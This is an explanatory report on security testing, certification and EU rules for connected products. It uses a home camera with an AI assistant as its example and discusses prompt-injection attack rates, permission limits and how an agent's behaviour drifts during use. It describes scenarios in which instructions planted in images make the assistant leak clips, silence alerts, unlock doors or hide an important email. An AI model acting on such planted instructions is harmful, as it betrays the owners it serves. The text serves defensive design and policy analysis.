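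The July card also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but noted that OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved. Testers made ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in total. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.2%. If the ten attempts in a scenario mostly repeat one another, it is more accurate to count each scenario once, which gives a bound of about 2.3%. Neither bound applies to an attacker who designs new attacks to get around the safeguards.

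Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Results might differ again for the home camera's assistant, which would receive planted instructions in pictures.

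### Checking what the assistant is allowed to do

A maker can avoid relying on these rates for a product's most dangerous functions. If the owner has to approve each clip transfer, for example, the server that stores the recordings can enforce that rule in ordinary software, whatever request the language model sends.

A laboratory can test such a rule without guessing what might fool the model. Testers can replace the model with a program that sends every command the assistant can issue, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. They then request clips without approval, reuse an old approval, and try to use the approval for one clip to obtain another. They can also read the server's code. Like the signature check on the firmware, this test has a yes-or-no result for a fixed version, and showing the camera a more persuasive notice would not change that result.

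Isolating the model that reads the recordings from the part of the assistant that handles commands can limit the damage further. The model would return only a time and a choice from a short list, such as "person" or "no person", and the other part would receive no text from the recordings. A planted notice could still cause a wrong choice from the list, but it could not pass a new instruction to the part that handles commands.

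Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind because training alone has not made models reliably resistant. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic compliance task is to list everything an agent can do, all the data and systems it reaches, and everyone it affects. A laboratory would need the same list, since it cannot test a limit on an action that nobody has identified.

Permission limits also have weaknesses. Owners may approve requests without reading them, and a manipulated assistant could describe a transfer misleadingly. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore write the approval message and show the actual clip and recipient. The software that enforces the limits can also contain errors, though these are easier to find and correct than a model's weaknesses.

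A manipulated assistant can also do harm within its permissions. In one competition scenario, the harmful action was to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The home camera's assistant is allowed to change alert settings, so an attacker could use it to silence the alerts before a burglary. The maker could require approval for that too, but each extra approval makes the assistant less convenient. No permission setting can stop the assistant from wrongly telling the owner that nobody came to the door, or stop the recognition model from missing a burglar because of their jacket.

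These are good reasons to test the model too, but for serious actions the limits deserve more weight, because they hold no matter how often an attacker fools the model.

### What a certificate could honestly state

A certificate could not truthfully call the assistant "secure against prompt injection". It could report the firm checks and the measured rates separately, along with the conditions of the test. For the home camera, it might state:

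- On the test date, with the listed versions of the firmware, app, cloud software and language model, the server refused every clip transfer that the owner had not approved. This included tests in which the laboratory issued commands in place of the model.
- The assistant can change alert settings without approval, so an attacker who manipulates it may be able to silence alerts.
- Two specialists spent ten days trying to plant instructions, with all safeguards on, and adapted their methods as they went. They made 300 attempts in 30 different scenes and silenced the alerts in four of the scenes.
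- These results do not predict how often other attackers will succeed.

The laboratory could report on the recognition model in a similar way, giving the share of people the model missed under stated conditions and how much time the testers had to design clothing that would fool it.

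## Whether mandatory testing or certification makes products more secure

The home camera's maker could pay for a careful test of the AI assistant and publish an honest certificate. Governments have to decide whether to make it do so before the camera goes on sale. The usual argument for binding tests has five premises:

1. Buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one.
2. Makers therefore spend too little on security.
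3. Voluntary labels and certificates do not solve the problem.
4. A test before sale measures security well enough to be worth requiring.
5. The benefit of requiring it exceeds the cost.

The evidence for the first two is considerably better than the evidence for the last two.

### What buyers can see

In a 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer a price for average quality. Owners of good cars refuse that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

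Secure cameras can disappear from the market when buyers cannot tell them from insecure ones. Suppose buyers would pay £60 for a secure camera and £40 for an insecure one, and the two cost £52 and £35 to make. If half the cameras are secure but all look alike, buyers will pay about £50. The maker of the secure camera loses £2 on each sale, so it leaves the market or stops spending on security. Once buyers realise that only insecure cameras are left, the price falls to £40. Yet buyers valued the secure camera at £8 more than it cost to make, and the insecure one at only £5 more.

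Shoppers lack basic information about smart products. The US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, found no stated update period for 89% of the products it reviewed in *Smart Device Makers’ Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting*.

People respond to security information, at least in experiments. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) summarises three. Blythe, Johnson and Manning found that clear security information before purchase can lead people to choose more secure devices. Gopavaram and colleagues found that people would pay more for privacy if a clear indicator showed how much each product offered. Emami-Naeini and colleagues found that people would pay more for both security and privacy, in a study that gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. But experiments draw attention to this information, while shoppers in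 a store also consider price, brand and picture quality.

Sales figures suggest that buyers can at least partly see how secure a product is. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues matched a Dutch consumer association's expert ratings with almost four years of sales at a large online shop. Devices that scored 1.5 points higher out of ten for security and privacy sold 56% more, with price and other factors held constant. The link was weaker for expensive devices. Devices with full details of their update support on the shop's site also sold 69% more than others.

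These figures do not show that security caused the extra sales. A company that is careful about security may also have a better-known brand or a better app. About 5% of Dutch households belong to the association, so some customers may have followed its advice. Customers probably did not learn about security from one another, because their ratings of the devices did not correlate with the experts' security ratings.

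### Whether makers invest too little

Even a fully informed buyer may not pay for security that protects someone else. If attackers take over thousands of cameras and use them to flood a website with traffic, the website's owner suffers most of the damage. Economists call this an externality, and it is a reason to expect too little investment in security, separate from buyers' lack of information. A label cannot remove the externality because it only informs the buyer.

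*Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices*, a 2025 roadmap for automated testing, says that manufacturers have hardly any incentive to invest in more secure devices. Test results give some support to this view. In *Time Will Tell*, Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán (2026) analysed ratings for 428 cameras, printers and speakers from 23 manufacturers. A European consumer association had tested each device with dozens of yes-or-no checks. Ratings for cameras released between 2016 and January 2024 showed no trend, and those for printers fell. Only three manufacturers clearly improved. Some basic features, such as support for software updates, disappeared from one model and returned in a later one, which suggests that many companies have no consistent security policy.

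The cameras already averaged 7.9 out of ten, however, which partly explains their flat trend. The association also picks popular models, which may be better than obscure ones. Some old weaknesses may have become rare without much legal pressure. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a study of 170 devices with available manuals, which found a documented default password for only 4.7% of them. Manuals can omit default passwords, but if the figure is roughly right, a ban on shared ones would change few products.

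Pressures other than testing before sale can also make companies invest in security. In *Time Will Tell*, manufacturers based in the US had better results than those based in several other countries, even though European product rules are stricter. Vetrivel and colleagues suggest that tougher enforcement or class-action lawsuits may explain this. Lawsuits work less well when a court can't identify or reach the company, as may be the case with the seller of an unbranded camera on an online marketplace.

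### Whether voluntary marks close the gap

A voluntary mark would help buyers if it went only to secure products. If the check is weak, companies that customers would otherwise distrust may gain the most from the mark and so have the strongest reason to apply, a problem known as adverse selection.

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more likely to be untrustworthy than other sites. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that checked websites for safety. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

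TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change its website, policies or practices first. Both sides could be right, because certification can improve each site that applies and still attract a worse group of applicants. TRUSTe also certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked at safety more broadly. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Just over 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standard, so the seal was a poor signal of trustworthiness but not a sign of fraud.

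The product labels most exposed to adverse selection are those that makers can get by declaring their own compliance. A stricter check is the obvious remedy, and Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with a competitor whose requirements were somewhat stricter. But few makers will pay for a demanding certificate that their customers do not ask for.

Making a weak mark compulsory would end adverse selection, because every product would need it. The mark would no longer help buyers choose between products, so any benefit would have to come from the minimum standard it sets. Harm to third parties is a reason to set a minimum standard, because people could still buy cheap, insecure cameras even if a voluntary mark were reliable.

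### What evaluations catch and miss

A mandatory test is useful only if products that pass it tend to be more secure. The Common Criteria, under which laboratories evaluate products against a document the manufacturer writes, provide the longest record for checking this.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, compared 5,356 current and past certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. Their program linked 362 certified products to at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, but 41% were already public by the certification date. A laboratory may have overlooked some of that 41% or judged that they did not affect the part it was examining. Others may be matching errors, because about one in ten of the program's product matches was wrong.

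The 362 products with a known vulnerability are about 7% of the total, but this figure is probably too low because the program could find only 684 of the certified products in the database. Just over half of those 684 had a known vulnerability. Products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them, so that share is too high to apply to certified products in general.

If deeper evaluations worked, products that went through them should have fewer or less serious flaws. Janovsky and colleagues measured this using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The depth of the laboratory's search for vulnerabilities had almost no correlation with the number of flaws later found (−0.08) and a correlation of −0.34 with their average severity. The overall assurance level had no significant correlation with the number of flaws and a correlation of −0.28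 with their severity.

Fewer severe flaws would be a benefit, but certification may not be the cause. Makers choose high assurance levels for different kinds of products than they choose lower levels for, and these products may differ in how much code they contain and how they connect to networks. Researchers also examine some products much more closely than others, and find more flaws where they look harder. The study leaves out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database. It also has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification made products safer.

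### EUCLEAK and TPM-FAIL

Even the most thorough evaluations available have missed some flaws. One such flaw left the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts, open to a side-channel attack. These attacks work out a secret from physical traces of a calculation, such as how long it takes or the electromagnetic signals it gives off. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, used electromagnetic signals to extract a secret key from the YubiKey, which would let an attacker make a working copy of the device.

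The flaw was in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. It went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, according to NinjaLab, the French laboratory where Roche works. The evaluations included the vulnerable part of the software, according to a passage from the paper quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024), so a narrow scope does not explain the failure. They were done at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the two most demanding levels of vulnerability analysis. But the evaluations were probably not all independent searches, because evaluators can build on earlier results for the same chip.

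*TPM-FAIL* (2019) describes a similar failure in an STMicroelectronics chip that stores a computer's keys. Researchers recovered signing keys by timing how long the chip took to produce signatures, and they could do this remotely. This chip's certificate, too, was supposed to show that it resisted side-channel leakage, which includes timing attacks. In a third case, ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's software generated keys affected Estonian identity cards. The cards had a French certificate from 2013, and the Estonian government learned of the problem in September 2017.

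These cases prove that a top-level certificate does not rule out a serious flaw. They provide less evidence of how often evaluation fails, because the flaws that laboratories find before certification seldom become public. EUCLEAK also required specialised skill and physical access to the device, so someone who wanted to take over thousands of home cameras would look for an easier way. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes the security company NCC Group's work to reproduce the attack and calls it "particularly crafty".

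For the home camera, a short list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether it accepts unsigned firmware, could therefore be more useful than a long evaluation. A legally required minimum score for the assistant's resistance to planted instructions would be much harder to justify, because measured resistance varies so much with the attacker.

### When the maker pays the laboratory

A maker that chooses its own laboratory can avoid one with a reputation for strictness. The laboratory may be paid even when a product fails, but it wants the maker to come back with the next model. The incentive to be lenient is stronger when a certifier is paid only for approvals, and Edelman (2006) warned that tough rules are unlikely under that arrangement.

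It is unclear how much this affects product laboratories. Website seals are a different business, with much lighter checks. Neither *EUCLEAK* nor *TPM-FAIL* offers evidence that a laboratory was lenient with a customer. The flaws may just have been difficult to find, and a laboratory with no financial interest in the result could have missed them too.

Government involvement in certification did not prevent the EUCLEAK flaw. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had the flaw, and they needed updated software and a new certificate. The office is a public authority and does not compete for customers, but private laboratories normally do the technical work in the German system.

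Other arrangements remove part of the tester's incentive to please the manufacturer. In India, an official body assigns the laboratory, so a camera maker cannot choose a lenient one, but the maker still pays. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration do not depend on device makers for repeat business, but they mostly judge tests that the company ran or paid for. Neither arrangement gives examiners better methods for finding unknown flaws. Public bodies also have their own interests, such as helping domestic manufacturers or clearing a backlog.

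A government could keep using private laboratories and have a second laboratory, chosen at random, retest a sample of approved products. If the government published the results, a lenient laboratory would risk its reputation. Retesting would catch carelessness and favouritism, but not a flaw that neither laboratory could find.

### Whether companies obey a binding rule

A legal requirement can improve products only if makers follow it. Some compliance figures are available for the UK's PSTI Act, which has been in force since April 2024.

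The government commissioned a survey of manufacturers shortly before the law took effect. Only 33 of the 394 companies it identified took part, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), and some were reluctant because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. Actual compliance was therefore probably lower than in the survey results.

Others checked products within days of the start date. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reported that the testing company SafeShark examined 124 products. The Independent's *Big tech brands selling customers short on security* reported that the consumer group Which? looked for the update policies of 128 brands. Which? also examined 282 Amazon, eBay and Temu listings for cameras and doorbells in *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*.

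*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), part of a longer-running project, records whether makers worldwide publish a way to report security flaws and whether they say how quickly they will respond. Together, these checks are close to one of the act's three rules.

| Source | What it checked | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
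| DSIT, before the law applied | 33 makers' own answers about all their products | Passwords 52%, contact for reporting flaws 58%, update period 27% |
| Advanced Television, first days | 124 products against the act's requirements | 26% |
| The Independent, first days | Update policies of 128 brands | 59% |
| Which?, first two days | Update policies for 282 marketplace listings | 12% |
| Panesar and colleagues, 2025 | Reporting policy and response times of 491 makers | 28% |

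The rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend, but they show that many companies missed a deadline they had known about for months. Manufacturers told the government's researchers that the rules were generally easy to implement, except the one on update periods, so difficulty may explain some failures on that rule. Companies could also technically comply in ways that were of little use. Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* found that some brands promised only a year of updates.

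The worst results came from online marketplaces. None of the 82 Temu listings met the rule on update periods, and only two of the 100 on eBay did. Most of the products had no recognisable brand, so they had no company website where a policy could be published. The act does not make the marketplaces responsible, so a law that binds identifiable companies can miss the products that most need attention.

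Panesar and colleagues have comparable figures for several years only on reporting policies. The share of makers with a reporting policy rose by about four percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and dipped in 2023, when the researchers expanded their list. It then jumped from 24% to 36% in 2024, the year the act took effect, and reached 41% in 2025. The jump is consistent with the law having worked, and some makers cite the act by name in their new policies.

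A comparison between countries is less clear. The researchers also looked at the makers of popular products in large shops:

| Shops in | Makers with a reporting policy, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% |
| US | 45% | 78% |

The US improved most, although it has no equivalent national law for consumer products. The UK law may have raised the American figure as well, because a maker that writes a policy for British customers usually puts it on a website that everyone can read. A simple comparison, which would suggest that the UK law achieved nothing after 2024, may therefore be misleading. Companies were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and the researchers changed how many makers they counted in each shop, both of which could also have affected the figures.

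Dutch figures suggest that retailers are more likely to list an update period when a regulator supervises them. Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán analysed 34,187 product pages in *Missing, Present and Conflicting*. Dutch retailers, which a regulator oversees, listed an update period for up to 92% of devices. Amazon's EU sites did so for fewer than 1%, and Temu for none. Differences in the products sold may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

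The UK regulator, OPSS, has so far mainly advised companies and helped them correct mistakes. In the year to March 2026 it completed more than 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 reporting policies, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. The report's account of this work does not give the share that complied.

None of these figures measures how hard the products are to hack. A published email address helps only if someone at the company reads the reports and fixes the flaws. In 2025, for example, the link to Tefal's reporting policy in its product manuals no longer worked.

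### Costs, delays and small firms

A Common Criteria evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues. The cost per unit depends mostly on how many units the maker sells. A $300,000 evaluation of a camera adds 30 cents per unit if the company sells a million, but $60 if it sells 5,000.

Suppose that testing prevents one break-in for every 1,000 cameras and that each break-in would do $500 of damage. The benefit is then 50 cents per camera, which makes the evaluation worthwhile for the large maker and far too expensive for the small one. These numbers are invented. The weakest point in the case for compulsory laboratory testing of ordinary consumer products is that nobody has good figures for how many break-ins a test prevents.

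Simpler rules cost companies less, but they still cost something. The UK act requires no outside testing, yet 16 of 31 makers in the government survey had paid or planned to pay for some, and two-thirds had taken or planned to take legal advice. Companies were unsure which products the law covered and worried about having to scrap stock already in warehouses. The government had forecast the costs and benefits in advance, and RPC's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023), an opinion from the committee that reviews such estimates, rated the forecast fit for purpose. That rating covers only the forecast. The government was still asking businesses about the law's actual effects in August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

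Testing delays can also reduce security. If a new camera has better protection than the model it replaces, people keep buying the old one while the new one waits for a laboratory to test it.

Small firms have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost, and they often know less about the rules. Over half of small and medium-sized European companies are unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the Linux Foundation's *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance*. Exempting small firms would be a poor solution, because less experienced manufacturers tend to have weaker security. In *Time Will Tell*, younger manufacturers and those with fewer models did worse in the tests. Only 16 of the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added to their list in 2025 had a reporting policy. Free test tools and clear instructions would help such firms more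 than an exemption, and would also protect their customers.

The costs and benefits therefore favour cheap, specific requirements, such as signed updates and no shared passwords, for all connected products, with spot checks after sale. Compulsory laboratory evaluation makes more sense for products like smart-meter gateways, where one flaw could affect a whole city.

### Isolating the effect of a mandate

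No study appears to isolate the effect of making a security scheme mandatory. Comparing certified products with uncertified ones does not isolate it, because makers that seek certificates differ from those that do not. Comparing products from before and after a law mixes its effect with those of everything else that changed in those years, including other countries' laws.

A better study would run the same security tests on products that a new rule covers and on similar products that it does not, both before and after the rule takes effect. Singapore created roughly these conditions in April 2021, when it made its cybersecurity label compulsory for home routers but left it voluntary for cameras. Researchers would need independent test results from before that date for both routers and cameras.

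The European consumer association's tests could provide a simpler comparison over time. The camera results that Vetrivel and colleagues analysed end with models released in January 2024, three months before the UK act took effect. Applying the same checks to newer cameras would show whether the flat trend has changed, but not whether any change was due to the UK act or the EU's radio equipment rules.

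## What happens to a certificate when the product changes

A certificate names a specific version of a product, but the home camera is updated often. If the maker issues new firmware every four weeks, a five-year certificate will span about 65 versions, and the laboratory will have examined only one of them. When the supplier of the assistant's language model switches to a new model, the camera's firmware and hash stay the same, but the assistant may respond differently to a written notice held up to the lens.

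Retesting after every change would delay urgent fixes and cost more than most makers could afford. But if changes never affected the certificate, a maker could get a simple product certified and then turn it into a different one.

### Substantial modification in EU law

Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a change made after a product enters the market is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the product requirements in Annex I or alters the intended purpose that the maker assessed. Read literally, "affects" would include a patch that makes the product more secure. The Commission's guidance avoids this by basing the decision on whether the change brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not consider. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security-testing company SCHUTZWERK, points out that the decision does not depend on the version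 number or the amount of altered code.

A small change can therefore be a substantial modification. In its March 2026 draft of the guidance, the European Commission gives the example of adding a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the user's device. This is a substantial modification if the maker never considered that someone might steal the tokens.

After a substantial modification, the maker must sign a new declaration, but Orrick notes that the new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. The maker must also reconsider the support period, which does not restart automatically. After any other update, the maker must still keep its risk assessment and technical file accurate.

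Article 3(23) of the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, covering any change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under both laws, a maker that assesses a future feature and builds the safeguards before the first sale can switch the feature on later without a new assessment. A maker that assessed its own product also decides whether a change is substantial, and no authority has to agree before the update goes out.

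### Four changes to the home camera

| Change | New assessment under the CRA? | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| A patch for a flaw in the video service | No, unless the patch creates new risks | The maker, and people who read the release notes |
| Recognition of familiar faces | Yes, unless the maker assessed it in advance | Owners, who see the feature in the app |
| A new language model from the supplier | No, according to the draft guidance | The maker, if the supplier tells it |
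| An assistant that can unlock doors | Yes, unless the maker assessed it in advance | Owners, and any authority that reads the advertising |

Few would dispute that an ordinary patch that makes the camera reject a malformed message is not a substantial change, because it lowers the risk and leaves the camera's purpose alone. But according to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission amended the final guidance to say that a security update may be substantial if it introduces new or increased risks, for example by opening a new external interface. Suppose the maker fixed a weakness in the camera's encryption by moving the keys to another company's service. The draft guidance treats a very similar change as substantial, so the maker might have to finish a new assessment before shipping the fix.

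An update that lets the camera recognise familiar faces is harder to classify. Until now the camera has only detected that someone is there, and it would have to store data about visitors' faces to recognise them. Under the Commission's draft, an update is substantial if it makes an app start building behavioural profiles from its user's messages, but not if it adds group chat to a messaging app whose maker had already assessed the feature and designed the controls. A line in the camera's original file about possible "future recognition features" would probably not be enough, because under the draft the maker should already have assessed the specific risks. An authority could check whether the maker had done so only by asking for the file.

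If face recognition made the camera a high-risk AI system, it would need its first AI Act assessment once the rules for such systems apply.

### When the supplier replaces the model

The draft guidance says that a major change in a third party's cloud service "should not qualify as a substantial modification of the product", because the maker is not responsible for that service. The maker may still have to revise its risk assessment, strengthen its own controls or find another supplier. The draft only encourages makers to make sure that suppliers inform them of changes. SCHUTZWERK's account of the final guidance is consistent with this. A third party's generic service is a dependency that the maker must assess like any other component.

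This is the least convincing of the four answers. Under the CRA, whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on its effect on the product, regardless of who makes it. In Gray Swan's coding tests, even models from the same developer differed greatly in how well they resisted manipulation, so switching models could make the assistant much less resistant, even if the new model answered questions better.

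The exemption makes practical sense because a maker cannot assess a change it neither controls nor knows about. However, model suppliers often let customers stay on a named version for some time, so the maker can repeat its planted-instruction tests before moving to the next one. If the maker chooses the new model itself, or gives the assistant new permissions to make use of it, the change is partly the maker's own.

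Article 3(23) of the AI Act has no exception for changes by suppliers. If a supplier replaced the model behind the recruitment program that ranks applicants, the program's maker would have to ask whether the original assessment had foreseen the replacement. In the US, a related case falls under FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* lists the replacement of a critical third-party service that handles a significant portion of information as a "transformative" change. The provider's notice must include a copy of its business or security impact analysis, according to *Significant Change Notification*.

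### When the assistant can open the door

Giving the assistant control of the door lock is the clearest case of a substantial modification. The Commission's draft gives the example of a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines and is substantially modified when a later version can adjust and restart them. Once the assistant controls the lock, a planted notice that could previously make it leak a clip might make it unlock the door for a burglar.

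Even so, the door function may not need testing by anyone outside the company. Orrick reports that a maker can use internal control for the whole product if a harmonised standard covers the product's core functionality and the maker adds its own measures against the other risks. If the product is still mainly a camera, a camera standard that does not cover locks could be enough. On this reading, the assistant is also less likely to require a notified body.

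The CRA's product requirements apply to a camera sold before 11 December 2027 only if it later undergoes a substantial modification. Under the March draft, the maker would then have had to comply with the act "in its entirety". According to Orrick, the final guidance does not require makers to bring the whole of an older product into compliance. A camera from 2026 could therefore gain the door function in 2028 and keep its old login system. However, the maker would struggle to show that the new function was secure if an attacker could open the door by getting past a weak login.

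### When the patched version is the uncertified one

The Common Criteria tie a certificate to a version more strictly. Hikvision's certificate covers firmware V5.9.22. If the company released V5.9.23 to fix a flaw, the safer version would be uncertified until the certification body accepted it. A customer whose contract required the certified version would have to keep using V5.9.22, with its known flaw, or breach the contract.

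To bring a new version under the certificate, the maker writes an impact analysis that lists each change and the evaluation evidence it affects. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. For minor changes, it can confirm the new version in a maintenance report without a full evaluation. Major changes require a re-evaluation, but the laboratory can reuse earlier results for unaffected parts.

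Maintenance only establishes that the changes have not undermined the original evaluation. Checking whether attackers have learned new techniques since then requires a separate reassessment. A product may therefore have a recent maintenance report but a vulnerability analysis that is several years old.

Under EUCC, the EU's version of the scheme, the maker can avoid the delay by having its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. If someone then finds a critical vulnerability, the maker can release the patch while the laboratory is still re-evaluating it.

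These rules give makers another reason to choose a narrow target. A certificate for the home camera's security chip alone would stay valid through every firmware update and every new language model, because none changes the chip. A certificate for the whole camera would be much more informative at first but would need review within weeks.

Losing an EUCC certificate could also affect a product's compliance with the CRA. At a June meeting recorded in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), participants asked what would happen under the CRA if a certification body withdrew a certificate that the maker had relied on for presumption of conformity.

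### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes together with the device. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the home camera's maker sold a version for detecting epileptic seizures, the plan would need three parts:

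- A description of the modifications, specific enough for the maker to test each one. The maker might plan to retrain the model on recordings from dark bedrooms.
- A modification protocol, which explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It sets the pass marks in advance, such as detecting at least 95% of the seizures in recordings that the maker has kept out of training.
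- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination.

The maker can install the retrained model without a new application if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to let the camera unlock doors for ambulance crews. Separately, the FDA does not usually expect a new application for a patch that only strengthens security.

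Both the FDA and the CRA exempt changes that the maker foresaw, but an FDA reviewer reads the plan before the device goes on sale. The risk assessment for a self-assessed camera may never be read by anyone outside the company. But the FDA's approach works only if the maker can test a new model before patients use it. If a cloud supplier replaced its model without notice, the maker could not follow the plan.

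### A list of parts in China

China's label requires a new test and filing when the maker changes an item on the label's list of key parameters. Such a list is easy to apply, but the maker could switch to a new cloud model without changing any item on it.

A draft of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Labeling Management Measures*, the general rules for the label, also required a new filing after changes to "other factors that may affect the product's cybersecurity capabilities". A change that made the assistant easier to manipulate would fit that description. The duty to cancel a filing when the label no longer matches the camera's security helps only if someone discovers the mismatch.

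### Agents whose behaviour drifts

All these rules are written for changes that happen at a particular moment, but an AI agent may also change gradually while in use. Suppose a recruitment agent stores which candidates its users preferred and considers this when ranking new ones. After a year it may favour graduates of a few universities, although nobody has updated its software or model.

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Nannini and colleagues, separates three kinds of change during use. Choosing among documented tools or looking up documents is not a substantial modification if the provider tested and assessed this behaviour beforehand. Retraining the model on data from its users may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. The hardest kind is emergent drift, in which an agent combines tools in unexpected ways or accumulates memories that change its behaviour.

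Nannini and colleagues argue from this that some agents cannot lawfully go on sale. The provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements and continues to meet them. If an agent's behaviour drifts and the provider cannot trace the drift, the provider cannot tell whether the agent is still within the assessed limits, and so fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale. They call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk".

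That claim about timing is wrong. The paper says elsewhere that the requirements apply to systems placed on the market after the relevant dates. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the main date for stand-alone high-risk systems was four months away, and lawmakers have since moved it to December 2027. The argument also does not cover agents outside the high-risk class, such as the home camera's assistant.

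It is also unclear whether drift is a "change to an AI system" at all. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, one sign of a substantially modified product is that someone makes it available again. This doesn't happen when an agent slowly changes on a customer's server. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current framework, but their conclusion does not depend on it. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, so an agent that became inaccurate could breach the act even if its drift was not a substantial modification.

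The most important premise is that the drift is untraceable. The paper proposes saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set limit. A provider that did this well could trace the drift. The provider could also erase the agent's memory after each task, though this would make the agent somewhat less useful. Snapshots are much less helpful if an outside supplier can replace the underlying model, because the provider may then be unable to rerun an old decision.

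The AI Act also does not require an agent's behaviour to stay fixed. Its definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them, much as in an FDA change plan. The provider therefore has to set limits on how far the agent's behaviour can change and check that it stays within them, but does not have to predict every output.

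The difficulty depends on the type of harm. If the danger is a forbidden action, such as sending a file to a stranger, ordinary software can block it however much the agent has drifted. Software can't block the harm from the recruitment agent this way, because the agent's job is to rank candidates and the harm comes from ranking them badly. The argument is strongest for agents like this one, because their providers would have to keep measuring how well the agents make decisions after sale.

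## Vulnerabilities found after sale, and who looks for them

A product can become easier to attack even if nobody changes it. The EUCLEAK flaw was in Infineon's software for 14 years before a researcher found it, and its publication immediately put every affected device at greater risk. Examiners cannot list undiscovered flaws before a sale, so the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also gives makers duties that continue after it.

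### The maker's duties during the support period

Throughout the support period, the maker must deal effectively with vulnerabilities in the product, including those in components made by other companies. The period should reflect how long people are likely to use the product. According to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu, the period must last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. The maker must state the end date when it sells the product, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

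A buyer can purchase a new camera after its support has ended. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* gives the example of 10,000 devices that a maker places on the market in January 2028 with support until January 2033. A distributor may still sell the leftover stock after that date. The support end date on the sales page may be the buyer's only warning.

The maker does not have to patch every flaw. According to the FAQs, a flaw that lets remote attackers run code on a smart home hub may need an immediate patch. If a router contains a faulty library that its firmware never uses, the maker can record the problem and remove the library in the next regular release. If an attacker would have to take apart an office printer and solder it to exploit a flaw, advice to users may be enough. The maker of a home camera could not assume the same, because a thief can take a camera off an outside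 wall and open it.

If the maker cannot bring a product back into conformity, it may have to withdraw the product from sale or recall it from customers. According to the FAQs, this is expected to be rare and to arise mainly with hardware. The maker is not responsible under the CRA if an owner switches off automatic updates and never installs a fix.

These duties cover products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. New EU product liability rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, the law firm Freshfields explains, makers remain responsible for defects caused by their failure to supply a security update that they could have supplied. The owner of a camera placed on the market in early 2027 may therefore have a claim for damage caused by a security flaw, even though the CRA does not require the maker to fix it.

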